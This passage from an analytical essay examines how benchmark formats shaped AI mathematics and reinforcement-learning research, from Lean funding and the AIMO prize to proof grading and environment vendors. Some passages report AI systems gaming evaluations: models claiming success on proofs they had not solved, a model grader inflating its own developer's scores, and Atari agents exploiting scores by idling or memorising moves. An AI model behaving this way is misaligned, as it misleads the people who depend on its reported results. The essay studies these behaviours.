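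To tell whether the fund favoured Lean, one would need the same count for the 251 losing submissions. If about 59% of those also named Lean, the fund merely reflected what applicants wanted to do. If the share was much lower, reviewers may have preferred Lean, or the Lean proposals may have been better.

Some of these grants make Lean more useful for later benchmarks. MIT News describes a project to connect Mathlib to a large database of number-theoretic objects. A project member wrote in the discussion with Morrison that the first priority on the Mathlib side was to define the objects in the database. Each new definition lets people state more problems in Lean and gives future applicants another reason to choose Lean.

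Other money went directly to Lean. In 2025 Alex Gerko, the founder of XTX, gave $5 million each to the nonprofit that develops Lean and to Mathlib. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* explains that machine-checked proofs let people and AI systems build on each other's work, and that a larger library would provide data for future AI tools. This is close to the argument that formal proofs make a good training signal. The announcement doesn't mention miniF2F or any other benchmark.

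In March 2026 Renaissance Philanthropy (2026) announced another $13.5 million for the AI for Math Fund, bringing the total to $31.5 million. Of the new money, $10.5 million was for a second round of grants, and the rest was for micro-grants and other support for the field.

### Companies that build on Lean

Private investment is larger. Harmonic raised $120 million in November 2025, at a valuation of $1.45 billion, and Axiom raised $64 million that autumn. Pike, in *Hidden Theorems*, writes that these two companies and Google DeepMind focus mainly on proofs of pure mathematics in Lean. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* quotes Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, as saying that "it feels like every week now some startup founder contacts us." This doesn't show that investors cared which language a company used. They may have wanted a company that was good at mathematics and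 left the choice of proof assistant to its engineers.

Lean would have been a strange choice for engineers who wanted the most training data. Pike searched the code-hosting site GitHub and found about 251,000 files of Lean proofs, compared with 624,000 for other proof assistants, including 339,000 for Rocq. The number of theorems per file varies, and some files are incomplete or duplicates, but Pike considers it safe to say that at least half of all public formal theorems are outside Lean.

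But many of the other proofs are about compilers, operating systems and aircraft, while Mathlib covers the pure mathematics that these companies started with. Published scores may also matter. The published results for the recent provers that Jiang and colleagues list, such as DeepSeek-Prover and Seed-Prover, are in Lean, so a company using Isabelle would find it harder to show investors that its prover was better. That would be steering by format, but no company or investor in these accounts has given it as a reason.

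### Why mathematicians chose Lean

Lean's popularity with mathematicians began before miniF2F. Paulson's April 2026 essay *Why not just use Lean?* describes how it happened. By 2014, other proof assistants had verified several famous results, including the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres. Few mathematicians were impressed, partly because the proofs did not involve the elaborate structures common in modern research. Tom Hales, who had proved the Kepler conjecture, suggested building a library of definitions for such structures and chose Lean for it. Kevin Buzzard heard about the idea and tried Lean for teaching.

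Lean's users also abandoned the preference for constructive proofs, which show that something exists by producing it. Mathematicians routinely use arguments that don't meet this standard, and Paulson thinks Rocq's users gave Lean an opportunity to attract mathematicians by preferring constructive proofs for so long.

The early donations fit this account better than they fit an explanation based on benchmarks. The Simons Foundation says that in summer 2021 the Lean community took up the mathematician Peter Scholze's request to check a difficult new proof. That autumn Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon University $20 million for a centre focused on Lean. miniF2F appeared in the same few months, too late to have had much influence on the gift. Han and Polu had already worked on a prover for Lean before they published the benchmark. miniF2F may have helped AI researchers see the advantages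 of Lean, but the library and its users were already attracting money.

Mathlib and its community explain Lean's lead better than automation does. Paulson, who created Isabelle, argues that it has the best automation of any proof assistant. Its main tool, Sledgehammer, selects facts that might help with a goal, sends them to outside provers, and tries to rebuild in Isabelle any proof they find. Paulson also finds Isabelle's proofs easier to read and prefers its simpler types. In Lean, a type can depend on a number, as in "lists of length n", and the system may treat lists of length n + 1 and of length 1 + n as different types. Paulson has an interest in the comparison and gives no measurements. But if he is even roughly right about automation, Lean would not have had the advantage over Isabelle that it had over Metamath in the GPT-f experiment. He accepts that Lean's library and community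 matter, and advises people to use Lean if their colleagues know it or its library contains what they need.

Paulson has also heard that anyone proposing to formalise mathematics now has to explain why they are not using Lean. If grant reviewers expect this explanation, researchers could find it hard to avoid a popular language even when no benchmark requires it. The remark is second-hand, though, and the AI for Math Fund did support a project for a language other than Lean, "Copilots for Isabelle". The project is worth about $1 million, according to the University of Sheffield's *Sheffield to lead $1M project on AI-powered theorem proving*. That is about the most the fund offered for any project. The winners listed in Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* also include "Leaning and Rocq'ing" and "Learning to do Math with Vampires and Spiders".

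### Translation between proof assistants

Choosing one formal language has traditionally meant giving up the others' libraries, because the systems use different logics and their tactics can be hard to interpret outside the system they were written for. Language models are making translation easier. Pike cites researchers who automatically translated 98% of miniF2F's theorems into Rocq in 2025. ProofGym has generated 50,000 formal statements in each of Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, and its developers are training a model to translate between the three languages. Paulson expects AI to translate clearly structured proofs easily, so that people would no longer need to worry about which proof assistant they choose.

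So far there is better evidence that statements can be translated than that proofs can. The Rocq version of miniF2F contains the theorems without their proofs, and high-school algebra needs few definitions that Rocq might lack. A theorem from current research may depend on hundreds of definitions in Mathlib, and someone has to supply equivalents before the theorem can be stated in Rocq. Still, the Rocq translation lets developers test a Rocq prover on nearly the same problems as a Lean prover, so who can compete depends less on a benchmark's original language.

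Translation could also strengthen Lean's position. Pike suggests converting proofs from the other systems into Lean, so AI companies could train on them and keep using Lean to generate and check proofs. The companies would gain a lot of data about software and hardware, and would have even less reason to support another proof assistant.

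## Mathematics: a final number, a written proof or a machine-checked proof

Organisers have tested AI systems on problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) using three formats. The system returns a whole number, a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, or a machine-checked proof of a statement written in a formal language. Human contestants answer six questions in prose, over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Markers award each solution up to 7 points, for a maximum of 42.

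### From formal statements to whole numbers

Daniel Selsam proposed the IMO Grand Challenge, whose rules gave miniF2F its name, to build an AI that would win gold by working inside Lean. He wrote rules and assembled a committee, but the project "never went anywhere," Rute (2024) wrote in *2nd AIMO Progress Prize*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum. In the same discussion, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalled that Selsam lost interest after becoming convinced that informal mathematics was the way forward.

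Many Olympiad questions ask contestants to determine a set of numbers, and Buzzard complained that the formal benchmark miniF2F gave solvers the answers to these. Leaving the answer blank doesn't work either, because a solver can fill in "the set of all n with the required property" and prove it correct in one line. Myers (2025), in *IMO 2025 problem statements*, posted unofficial Lean versions of that year's questions and noted that all five outside geometry were of this type. Myers also warned that companies reporting Lean results would be evading comparison if they did not all use the same formal version.

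In November 2023 the trading firm XTX Markets, whose founder later gave money to Lean, announced the $10 million AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize. The organisers wanted systems to read the same questions as human contestants and write solutions that experts could mark by Olympiad standards. On the Lean forum, in *AI Math Olympiad Prize*, Renshaw (2023) observed that the prize was "framed as informal-to-informal" and added, "I still think the best way to get there is through formal-to-formal." Buzzard preferred ordinary language because it made the "determine" questions easy to pose. Rute liked the promised prizes for partial progress, which the Grand Challenge had lacked, but worried that so much money would produce a hodgepodge of models like the Netflix Prize winner.

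A program, rather than experts or Lean, marked the first AIMO contests, called progress prizes. Teams entered through the data-science site Kaggle, and the program checked their answers against the correct whole numbers, which ranged from 0 to 999 in the first two rounds. One forum member thought this might be the best format for the time being, since language models were still poor at formal proofs and their proofs in prose were hard to check. Buzzard would give no marks for an unproved answer to a proof question, but accepted that an answer is worth something when it is hard to find. Buzzard also advised the prize, but when a user posted the third round's leaderboard on the forum, Buzzard replied, "This has nothing to do with Lean though."

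### Eleven attempts and a vote

One sample question for the second round involves three airlines that fly from an island every 100, 120 and 150 days. Contestants must find the largest number of consecutive days guaranteed to pass without a flight, whatever the airlines' starting dates. A program can find the answer, 79, by trying every combination of starting dates, which the mathematician Terence Tao estimated would take about 7 million calculations. A written solution would have to show that every timetable leaves a gap of at least 79 days and that some timetable leaves no longer gap. Both get the same mark when only the final number is graded. Most of the winning entries in the first round used a language model to write programs of this kind.

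A team can also combine many attempts without knowing which of them are sound. Suppose that a model gets the right answer in 40% of its attempts, independently each time, and that the team runs it eleven times and submits the most common answer. If the errors scatter so widely that no two wrong attempts agree, the right answer wins whenever it comes up at least twice:

1 − 0.6¹¹ − 11 × 0.4 × 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

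The two subtracted terms are the chances of getting no right answers and exactly one. The team submits the right number 97% of the time, even though 6.6 of the eleven attempts are wrong on average. A marker who picked one attempt at random would find the right number only 40% of the time, and a valid proof less often, because a faulty argument can end in the right number. Voting fails when wrong attempts agree. If they all gave the same answer, the right one would need six of the eleven votes, and the team would succeed only about 25% of the time.

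Rute called majority voting "very inefficient" because it provides no signal for when to stop. If the same model could write a valid Lean proof 40% of the time, it could stop as soon as the proof checker accepted one, after 2.5 attempts on average.

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes an entry to the third round that ran OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b up to eight times per problem, stopping early if four attempts agreed. It averaged 39.3 out of 50 over 21 runs. Nitarach tried giving the attempts different strategies, such as working backwards, to make their errors less alike, but none of the changes reliably helped. A smaller model with the same number of attempts scored about eight points lower.

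Nitarach attributes the failure to errors that were already scattered, citing 19 negative estimates of the correlation between attempts. Those estimates are not evidence of scatter, because the paper's formula always gives −1/(N − 1) for N attempts, whatever the model does. There is better evidence that errors sometimes cluster. According to the contest's hosts, gpt-oss-120b found the right answer at least once in 20 attempts on about 45.5 of the 50 private problems. Voting evidently discarded some right answers that were less common than a wrong one, though the extra attempts and possibly different problems account for part of the gap between that figure and the voting scores.

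### Prizes for the best number

In the first round of the AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize, XTX Markets split about $254,000 among the top five teams and reserved the rest of a $1.048 million pool for the first team to score at least 47 out of 50. Teams had to publish their code, data and model to collect their prizes. PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024) counts 1,161 teams in that round, and NVIDIA's *Math Test?* counts more than 2,200 in the next, which NVIDIA won. A forum post by Deleted User 968128, *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025), gives the third round's prize fund as $2 million.

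| Round | Best entry | Score | First prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Team Numina | 29/50 | $131,072 |
| 2025 | NVIDIA | 34/50 | $262,144 |
| 2026 | Leaderboard leader in April | 46/50 | About $270,000 |

The scores understate the progress because the organisers raised the difficulty to national Olympiad level in the second round and roughly IMO level in the third. The leader in April 2026 was one problem short of the 47 needed for a further $1,589,248.

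Luck affected who won the smaller prizes. In the first round, one entrant resubmitted another team's published program unchanged, finished in the top five and declined the money. Nitarach ran one system 21 times, and its scores ranged from 34 to 42.

The prizes probably had little effect on which models were built. During the second round, the top score rose from 10 to 18 within days of the release of QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and rose again after the organisers allowed DeepSeek-R1. Rute concluded that ordinary research at the large laboratories was driving the contest more than the contestants' ideas were. NVIDIA did use data and techniques from its winning entry to build a commercial model, Llama Nemotron Ultra, but Igor Gitman, a team member, said the team would have been working on mathematical reasoning even without the contest.

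### From an answer key to a reward

The check that graded these contests also works in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Suppose the model that is right 40% of the time writes ten solutions to a training problem, and four are correct. A program extracts the final number from each solution and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO, a common training method, then subtracts the group's average reward, 0.4, from each reward. Before rescaling, the four correct solutions have an advantage of 0.6 and the other six have an advantage of −0.4, so training makes the four more likely and the six less likely. If one of the four reached the right number through a false step, training reinforces that step too.

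*AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA's team used the same check to filter training data. The team collected 540,000 problems from an online forum for competition mathematics and generated millions of solutions with QwQ and DeepSeek-R1. Where they had an answer, they kept only the solutions that reached it, and then trained smaller models on them.

About 260,000 of the problems, almost half, had originally asked for a proof. The team had a language model rewrite each as a question that required similar techniques but had a final answer. Since the new questions had no answer key, the team treated the most common answer among the generated solutions as correct. They also left proofs out of the set they used to measure progress, calling them "generally incompatible with an exact match evaluation framework." Well-funded teams rarely state in writing,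 as this one did, that the grading method determined what they worked on.

Other developers had similar incentives. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, written before the 2025 Olympiad, says that reinforcement learning for mathematics relied heavily on short-answer problems and that language models struggled with proofs.

### Right answers, bad proofs

In March 2025, researchers in Zurich and Sofia tested the weakness directly by giving models the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has six proof questions and the same 42-point scale as the IMO (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025, *Proof or Bluff?*). American students qualify for the USAMO partly through AIME, a contest with whole-number answers. The leading models already matched top human scores on AIME. Each model made four attempts at every USAMO question within hours of its release. Four former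 Olympiad contestants or team candidates marked the solutions, with two of them marking each question.

Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3 points out of 42. Most of the other models scored under 5%, including OpenAI's o1-pro, which got 1.2 points and cost $228 to run. The best of the models added later, an updated DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6. Only one of the 168 solutions written by the seven weakest models received full marks. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always claimed success.

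Some of the errors look like habits from training on final answers. Models checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern continued, which is often good enough to find a number. Many boxed a final answer, as they had been trained to do so that a program could find it, even when the question had no such answer. One problem was to find all positive integers k that make a certain expression a whole number. QwQ correctly worked out that every even number qualifies, but then became confused about the required format and boxed only 2.

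The low scores don't measure the effect of the format alone, because USAMO questions are also harder than AIME questions. Sheng and colleagues separate format from difficulty better, because they marked the answers and the reasoning on the same inequalities. Difficulty doesn't easily explain the boxed 2, though, since the model had already found the right set.

Using models instead of human markers would have hidden most of the problem. Given a marking scheme and a correct solution, o3-mini awarded QwQ's work 23.8 points, while the humans had awarded it 1.2. The newer o4-mini came closer to the human marks overall but gave OpenAI's models 41.3% more points than it should have, relative to other developers' models. A developer who had used o3-mini's marks as a training reward would have rewarded flawed proofs presented as correct.

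### Models that mark proofs

Four months later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Both wrote their proofs in prose, whereas Google's AlphaProof had worked in Lean the year before. GDN Online reports that the IMO committee graded Google's solutions and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. The announcement reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* describes Olympiad solutions as "hard-to-verify, multi-page proofs", with no number for a program to check. In *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal*, a post on the Lean forum, Asher (2025) pointed out that OpenAI's model used no Lean and had not been trained mainly for the Olympiad.

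Developers have published methods for training on proofs without a final number or Lean. In late 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model to write proofs, another to grade them and a third to check the grading. Other teams have given the grading model a list of points to look for in each solution and used its total score as the reward. This method worked even for a model with 4 billion parameters.

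NVIDIA followed DeepSeek's approach for the 2026 Olympiad. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained one version of the company's Nemotron model by reinforcement learning on 9,597 proof problems, using another model's grades as the reward. They trained a second version on examples of writing, grading and revising proofs, most of which were of grading.

At the contest, three versions of the model together wrote 384 proofs for each problem. Two versions then judged every proof eight times each, and the system accepted a proof only if all sixteen verdicts were favourable. If none passed, the models revised the most promising ones using the judges' criticisms. The 2025 AIMO entry had voted on final numbers and could stop once four answers matched, so a vote could succeed even if most of the reasoning behind it was wrong. That was no longer possible when all sixteen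 votes were on the same proof.

Official IMO markers gave NVIDIA's system 30 points, one above the gold-medal threshold. The model judges had estimated about 32 because they overrated two solutions that the official markers gave one point each. A separate panel of models made the same mistake. Adding votes doesn't correct an error that all the models share, whether they are choosing a number or judging a proof.

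RedNote, another Chinese company, did better. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that its model scored 42 out of 42. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. On the 2026 USAMO, M3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, scored 36 with a system that wrote, checked and repaired many candidate proofs. The best score in *Proof or Bluff?* was 12.6 on the previous year's questions, and an easier exam is unlikely to explain a nearly threefold rise.

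NVIDIA's two projects are useful to compare because three researchers worked on both and the problems came from the same online forum. The team converted proof problems into questions with numerical answers for a contest that checked numbers. When a later contest used human graders, the team kept 15,879 problems as proofs and built models to grade them. The change in grading is the most obvious reason for the new approach, but by 2026 the team also had much stronger models to generate and judge proofs, and DeepSeek had published a method for using them.

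### Referees and certificates

The AIMO Prize has since returned to its original plan. In June 2026 it announced a contest in which experts mark proofs for six IMO-style problems (AIMO Prize, 2026). Entrants can build only on OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus, three families of fully open models. MathArena, a set of mathematics tests run by several of the *Proof or Bluff?* researchers, uses both formats. It checks the final answer where a problem has one and has judges mark proofs criterion by criterion where a problem requires them, according to AIMS's *MathArena*, a catalogue entry from a Stanford laboratory.

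Numerical answers are less useful for research mathematics. Epoch AI's original FrontierMath benchmark, which OpenAI funded, contains expert-level problems with short numerical or symbolic answers. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) note in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* that such answers make automatic grading practical but are quite unlike a research proof. The newer *FrontierMath Erdős* benchmark uses open conjectures and requires formal proofs instead.

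Checking a written research proof requires a reader who knows the field. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee examined eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a relatively weak model, and found that every one depended on an unjustified claim. In one proof, a false statement was presented as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", and the reasoning that followed from it was correct. Eight proofs on three questions are too few to show how common the fault is, but this example shows why an outsider could miss it.

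First Proof began in February 2026 by publishing ten research problems for anyone to try, and it did not grade the attempts. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) says that the company consulted experts before judging at least five of its ten proofs likely to be correct. The organisers graded the second batch themselves, but Scientific American reports that an unclear threshold for success left the final scores slightly uncertain.

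For the third batch, in October, thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon for two days to mark anonymous solutions to ten problems. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, an academic team's system that calls several companies' models, solved nine problems for $1,888. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested directly, solved seven for $36. The reviewers scored exposition and citations separately, and found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions. Grading by final number or Lean proof would have given a correct solution full credit whether or not it acknowledged earlier work.

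The organisers also introduced negative marks, so that a wrong proof would score worse than no submission. The results chart in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) has blanks for problems to which Anthropic's system, Siege, did not submit solutions. DARPA, the AI for Math Fund and others paid for the batch, with unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI. Funders are evidently willing to pay for expensive grading when cheaper grading doesn't measure what they want to know.

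A few days earlier, OpenAI had published hundreds of manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions for 63% of the problems and special cases for another 27%. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, so a benchmark that accepts only computer-checkable objects could not have scored most of the others.

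Thirty referees could not have read all of this in two days. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, while a November article by the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics, says about 45% of the papers did. To check a result that has a Lean proof, a specialist only has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, but nobody had done this when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired fourteen others.

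The most famous case so far is the Riemann hypothesis, for which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude also produced a Lean proof. The proof passed checking in under 48 hours, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news feed *Math*. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the hypothesis, but its rules predate AI, and it has not decided who should receive the money.

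The same system can now work in all three formats. A general model can read a question in English, write a proof in prose and, increasingly, translate it into Lean. Myers expected something like this in 2024. He argued on the forum that AI would need informal mathematics because there is so much more of it to learn from, and formal mathematics to check its own work. The leading companies no longer have to choose one format, so a benchmark's format is much less likely to exclude their methods than it was in 2021.

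Grading costs are not converging, and this probably matters more now. Answer keys and proof checkers are still the cheapest to run in bulk. Model judges can share errors like those NVIDIA found, and the most reliable graders of research proofs are human readers who have to travel to Pittsburgh. Companies therefore still have a reason to train on problems with numerical answers or formal statements, even if they want models that write good proofs.

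It is harder to tell whether the early choice still matters for teams that depend on downloadable models. Such models had reached 46 out of 50 on AIMO's number questions by April 2026. In October, however, every solution by First Proof's one open-weight entrant, built on Kimi K3, contained major errors. The difference can't be attributed to the format, because First Proof's research problems are much harder than AIMO's Olympiad problems and the entrants were different. AIMO's new contest offers a fairer test. If its organisers also gave the same models number questions of similar difficulty, they could see how many of the right answers came with a proof.

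## Reinforcement learning: simulators with a built-in score

Answer keys were first used to grade mathematics contests and later to provide rewards for training. Reinforcement learning benchmarks have served both purposes from the start. A benchmark in this field is usually an environment, which is a program that an agent acts in step by step. The program keeps a running score, which researchers use both to train the agent and to compare it with other agents.

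### Observe, act, collect a reward

At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment responds with a new observation and a numerical reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can before the episode ends. OpenAI Gym, a free software library from 2016, standardized this loop. A researcher's program calls `reset` to begin an episode and `step` to send an action. `step` returns the next observation, the reward, a flag that marks the end of the episode, and diagnostic information. Since every Gym environment uses the same two commands, a researcher can switch from balancing a pole to playing Pong with few changes to the code. The interface has no separate channel for advice from an observer or questions from the agent.

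Many agents learn by estimating how much reward each action will eventually bring. Suppose an agent expects 2 points in total from jumping. It jumps, gets 1 point, and lands in a position where it estimates its best action is worth 3 points. If it discounts future points by a tenth per step, the jump now looks worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 points, which is 1.7 more than expected. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent raises its estimate by 0.1 × 1.7 = 0.17, to 2.17.

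Each correction is small, so this kind of learning takes a huge number of steps. It also needs a reward to appear eventually, because if all the estimates and rewards so far are zero, every correction is zero too.

### What an Atari emulator provides

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, into environments for reinforcement learning. The agent sees the screen, 160 by 210 pixels in 128 colours, and picks one of 18 joystick actions. Its reward is usually the change in the game's score since the previous frame.

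The emulator also speeds up repetition. In the original experiments, an agent trained on 5,000 episodes of up to five minutes each, or as much as 17 days of play. The emulator can run 100 times faster than the console, so it can simulate that much play in about four hours, plus the time the agent spends computing. A real robot would need the full 17 days, and a person would have to reset it after every fall.

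An agent that dies in a game loses only points, so the benchmark gives little reason to develop methods that avoid accidents during learning. Safety Gym later scored accidents separately, and BASALT set tasks that have no score at all. A score also may not measure what people want. In Tennis and two other games, the best of the simple baseline agents in 2012 did nothing, since an agent that never serves can't lose a point. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues mention agents that repeatedly collect small rewards and ignore the main goal of the game.

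Learning from people also fits the format badly. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on Atari games without showing them the score. People compared pairs of short clips, and the agents learned to do what people preferred. The researchers still used the score to judge the results. They also used the method to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which no standard benchmark scored. This took about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

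### Looking ahead in the emulator

Bellemare and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. The learning agents had only the screen (or, in one case, the console's memory) and their past rewards. The search agents could also save the state of the game, try out moves in the emulator, and return to the saved state before choosing one. These are average scores on five of the games, with a beginner's scores for comparison:

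| Game | Tree search | Best learning agent | Human beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 290,700 | 987 | 620 |
| Seaquest | 5,132 | 665 | 156 |
| Boxing | 100 | 44 | −2 |
| H.E.R.O. | 12,860 | 6,459 | 6,087 |
| Zaxxon | 22,610 | 3,365 | 820 |

Search did better than learning on 49 of 55 games, but it took about 15 seconds to choose each action. At 12 actions per second, a five-minute game requires 3,600 choices, which would take search 15 hours. The games and scoring are the same for both methods, so which one looks like the better investment depends heavily on whether the rules allow looking ahead and how much time they allow for it.

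The best-known result came under the stricter rules. DeepMind's Deep Q-Network (DQN) used a neural network to learn from the screen, whereas earlier learners had relied on features that people designed. It trained on each game for the equivalent of about 38 days of play, while the professional games tester it was compared with had practised each game for about two hours. Few methods that learn this slowly could have competed on a benchmark that counted training time against the score.

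Machado and colleagues cite a simpler method with well-designed features that matched DQN on several Atari games, so deep learning was not the only approach that could succeed there. DQN had the advantage that nobody had to design the features, and its success inspired much more work on neural networks.

By 2017 hundreds of papers had used the Atari games. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that it was "crucial" to use the same games for comparison because most publications in the field report Atari results. This is good evidence that a popular benchmark influences which problems researchers work on, although it concerns the benchmark's popularity more than its format.

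### Memorised moves and sticky actions

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, and neither did the original emulator. Each game started in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same result. An agent could therefore get a high score by memorising a good sequence of joystick moves and playing it back without looking at the screen.

DeepMind had tried to prevent this by starting each test game with a random number of idle frames. Machado and colleagues recommend "sticky actions" instead. On every frame, there is a 25% chance that the emulator ignores the agent's new choice and repeats the previous action. Suppose a memorised sequence changes action 20 times, which can happen in under two seconds. The chance that all 20 changes begin on the intended frame is

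0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003

or about 1 in 300. An agent that watches the screen can correct for a late jump, but a recording can't. In Machado and colleagues' tests, a program that memorised sequences did far worse with sticky actions, while DQN lost much less.

Sticky actions leave the games, controls and points unchanged, so comparing results with and without them is close to a pure test of format. They change what the benchmark rewards, from finding one good route through a game to recovering from small surprises, which is probably more useful outside a simulator.

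### Returning to a saved position

Learning agents notoriously failed at Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb down ladders, avoid a skull and reach a key before earning any points. Random moves almost never achieve this, so an agent has no points to learn from, and DQN scored zero.

In 2018 Adrien Ecoffet, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at Uber announced Go-Explore, which uses the emulator's ability to restore saved states. The program keeps an archive of the places it has reached. It picks a promising one, restores the game to that moment instead of replaying the dangerous route from the start, tries random actions, and adds any new places to the archive. A second stage then trains a neural network to follow the best routes despite sticky actions, so the finished agent plays without restoring saved states.

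Their 2021 paper in *Nature*, *First return, then explore*, also tests a version that never restores a state. It trains a network to play its way back to each promising place. The approximate average scores, with human averages for comparison, are:

| Version | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Restores saved states while exploring | 1.7 million | 103,000 |
| Plays its way back | 98,000 | 20,000 |
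| Average human | 4,800 | 6,500 |

Both versions received extra information about the games, such as which room the player was in. Without it, the restoring version scored about 44,000 on Montezuma's Revenge. The two versions also train differently, so restoring states may not explain the whole gap.

Critics of the 2018 announcement, including the Google researcher Alex Irpan, objected that it compared Go-Explore with methods that had to start every game from the beginning. Go-Explore's inventors replied that anyone could use the emulator's saved states, and that engineers who train robots in simulation can restore states too. The critics also wanted results with sticky actions, which the team then added.

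Bellemare and colleagues included saved states for research on planning, and they reported planning and learning separately. Go-Explore restored saved states, as a planner would, to produce a learning agent. A ranking that ignores this overstates how well the method would work on a physical robot, which nobody can restore to the moment before a fall. But the version that returns to earlier states by playing still scored far above the human average, so the idea of returning before exploring doesn't depend on restoring saved states.

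### Two robots called Hopper

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward. In Gym's version, it earns a point for every step it stays upright, plus a reward for forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. A fall ends the episode. A robot that stood still for all 1,000 steps would collect about 1,000 points. DeepMind's version rewards the robot only when it is upright and moving fast enough, so standing still earns nothing. A fall doesn't end the episode in this version.

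*Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compared algorithms on different versions of Hopper and found that the choice of version can drastically change which ones look good. The versions don't seem to represent each other, so a good result on one is weak evidence about another. They differ in more than the reward rule, since DeepMind's robot has four motors and Gym's has three. A funder who read that an algorithm was "best on Hopper" would need to know which version was used. Voelcker and colleagues complain that researchers seldom explain such choices, and that the field lacks a language for justifying them.

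Testing on many environments would help, but it takes a lot of computing time. The 2012 Atari study trained agents with five sets of features on 55 games, 30 times each, or 8,250 runs in total. If every episode had lasted five minutes, the emulator alone would have needed about four years on a single processor, even at full speed. Machado and colleagues give the computation required as one reason researchers copy rivals' scores from earlier papers instead of running the methods again. Those scores may come from different rules. For example, some studies end a training episode when the player loses a life, and others only when the game is over.

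Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, conclude that rigorous benchmarking in reinforcement learning will often require more computing time than researchers have. They want the field to use another kind of experiment alongside it. Until then, simulators may seem less demanding than they are, because one run takes little computing time but a reliable comparison can require thousands of runs, which favours well-funded laboratories.

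### DeepMind and Google

DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010, published its first Atari results in December 2013. Its network beat earlier learning methods on six of seven games and an expert human player on three. Google bought the company in January 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports.

The Atari work probably helped. In a public interview that March, Google's chief executive, Larry Page, showed the system playing games when he explained what interested him about DeepMind. Progress at a game is also unusually easy for a buyer to judge, since anyone can watch the agent miss the ball at first and later play better than most people.

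But Page was speaking to an audience after the purchase. DeepMind already had wealthy investors, had bid for Geoffrey Hinton's company a year before, and had reportedly discussed a sale to Facebook in 2013. Google was hiring neural network researchers anyway. The paper was published only weeks before the deal, so the buyers may have relied on private demonstrations or the staff's reputation. None of this shows that Google would have passed over DeepMind if DeepMind had demonstrated its methods on another kind of problem.

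By 2017, three of the four people who introduced the Arcade Learning Environment had worked at DeepMind, according to the affiliations that Machado and colleagues list. They were specialists in reinforcement learning, so DeepMind might have hired them even without the benchmark.

### Environments for sale

AI companies now buy environments for training language models to use software. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI laboratories, describe replicas of Airbnb, Excel and a Bloomberg terminal. Each task comes with a prompt and a grader, which may run software tests, compare a spreadsheet with a reference, or use another model to apply a list of criteria. This extends the verifiable-reward training that developers first used for mathematics and code.

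A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned $300,000 for a good replica of a product like Slack. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter. Customers who want exclusive use pay four to five times as much.

Estimates of total spending vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in *The Information* that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. In *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026), Wing VC estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year with coding and computer-use vendors, and expected it to spend three to five times as much in 2026, which would still be less than $500 million. Wing VC has little reason to understate demand, because it is an investor in Bespoke Labs, which builds such environments and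 raised $40 million in July (Dina, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, 2026). The higher figure was a plan under discussion, and it may have covered more kinds of work.

More recent figures show a large business, but most of them combine environments with other training data:

- Mercor, which supplies experts to train and test models, raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, reports annualised revenue of more than $2 billion, mostly from leading AI laboratories.
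- Snorkel AI (2026), another data supplier, announced $350 million in September, at a valuation of $3.5 billion.
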